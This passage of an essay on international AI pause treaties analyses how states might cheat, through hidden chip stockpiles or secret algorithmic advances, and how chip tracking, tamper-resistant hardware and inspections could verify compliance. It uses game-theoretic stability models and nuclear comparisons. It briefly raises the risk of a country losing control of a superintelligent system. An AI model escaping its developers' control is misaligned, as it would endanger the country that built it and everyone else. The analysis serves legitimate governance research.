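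Such a surprise is possible today. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, so if China secretly held the missing million, it would have nearly twice as many as outsiders thought. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. Long negotiations could therefore help create a hidden stock that later causes the treaty to collapse.

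A better algorithm would have a similar effect if it acted like extra computing power. The transformer, which cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, would be worth about 17 months of chip growth. A secret advance of that size would cut the window on the first day from 12 months to just over seven, and the agreement could hold for less than two months. Counting chips would not reveal the advance, and a state that discovered it could not lawfully leave in time, because the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice.

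The evidence is mixed on how much a small secret project could gain this way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more computing power, but that the amount developers need to reach the same level of ability varies by up to 61 times. That is almost six doublings, or nearly three years of progress at Gan's rate, so stealing the best developer's methods could matter more than hiding chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale and have helped smaller developers much less than the largest. This is somewhat reassuring, because a hidden cluster would probably be small.

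### Chips that report on themselves

If monitoring is too slow or expensive, governments could build some of it into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor attached. In a verification-only agreement, this processor would show other countries what the chip had been used for. In a rule-based agreement, it would also block forbidden work.

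They ask when a country would do better to break the agreement. Let cooperation be worth 1, let winning an AI race be worth *W*, let *D* be the chance that a race ends in disaster, and let *p* be the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. Losing the race is worth nothing. The agreement is stable if

*W × (1 − D) × p < 1*

If the value of winning, *W*, is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, the pause is stable as long as *p* is below 74%. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to 56%. Quick detection keeps *p* close to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

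A verification-only agreement becomes unstable if a country can gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone can respond. Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible in April 2025, because with nearly real-time verification a cheating country might have only hours to do so. In Gan's model a cheating country needs months to catch up, so detection that fast would leave the other side almost all of that time to respond. But verification hardware can monitor only the chips fitted with it, so countries would still have to rely on inspectors and spies to find a hidden stock of older chips.

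Verification-only agreements could also collapse very fast, because every member would still own chips that it could switch to forbidden work. Chips that enforce rules would slow the collapse, but a country that secretly learned to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable.

With the values above, their formula implies that a leading country with an 80% chance of winning the race would not join, although they suggest it might. Racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that country, compared with 1 for joining. It would join only if it put the risk of disaster at about 17% or more. The formula also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They admit that most states would prefer defeat to destruction, which makes racing more attractive than the formula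 implies.

### Fear of a shared disaster

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the temptation to cheat is much weaker than these models suggest. They reason that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as the usual argument for racing assumes, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would also threaten the country that built it, and even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy there. A country that understood these risks would not want to race against a rival that was holding back.

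Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good if *p* is at least 1/9, so a country needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back. They conclude that verification doesn't need to be close to perfect.

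Much of their disagreement with Gan comes down to how dangerous a secret project would be for the country running it. Gan assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe when only one country advances, and values a successful secret advance at

*(1 − risk) × 5 − 0.8*

At a 20% risk, cheating undetected is worth 3.2 to a country, well above the 2.5 from cooperation. Above a 34% risk, it is worth less than 2.5, so a country would not want to cheat even if it were sure to get away with it. Leaders who believed the risk was that high would face the situation in *The Manhattan Trap*. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and know the dangers. A government confident that it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

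Fear can also weaken an agreement by making the threatened response to cheating less believable. Gan tests a version with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so inspections don't deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold, but only until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe from a race to 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can hold for only about three days.

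### Missiles, uranium and chips

| | Missile attack | Nuclear breakout | Secret AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Minutes | About a year for Iran under the 2015 deal, days by 2025 | Months in Gan's model |
| What others can count | Missiles and launchers | Centrifuges and uranium | Most chips, but not ideas or copied models |
| What shortens the time | Moving missiles closer | More enriched uranium or better centrifuges | More chips or better algorithms |
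| How visible it is | Radar can see the launch | Inspectors can see it at declared sites | Satellites can find large data centres but not what they compute |

In all three cases, detection and decision-making use up some of the time available to respond, but missile warning is otherwise a poor guide to AI. A launch is a single event that radar can detect, and the missile's speed and range limit when it can land. A secret AI project has no comparable event to detect, and a state overtaken by one may not be at a decisive disadvantage.

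Nuclear breakout is a closer comparison to breaking an AI pause. In both cases a state needs specialised equipment and months of work, and inspectors can estimate the time left by counting machines. New AI chips may be easier to track than centrifuges. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company makes all the world's most advanced lithography machines and only three make the fast memory these chips need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check the design of data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants.

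Existing chips are harder to find. Satellites can pick out the largest data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves. Even in a known data centre, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted use, which is harder than measuring the enrichment level of uranium.

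The nuclear comparison is weakest on the speed of change. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year, but Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If enrichment worked like that, Iran's one-year breakout time would have shrunk to between six days and four months within a year, without any new centrifuges. A pause that restricted research should slow this fall, though Barnett thinks such restrictions would be hard to verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Running these models for longer can make them more capable, and a limit on training does not prevent this.

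Cheating on an AI pause is also harder to undo than enriching uranium. A state caught enriching uranium can hand it over for inspectors to weigh. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and Barnett knows of no reliable way to prove that a state has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few can run it afterwards. Inspectors therefore need to catch the cheating before training ends, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.
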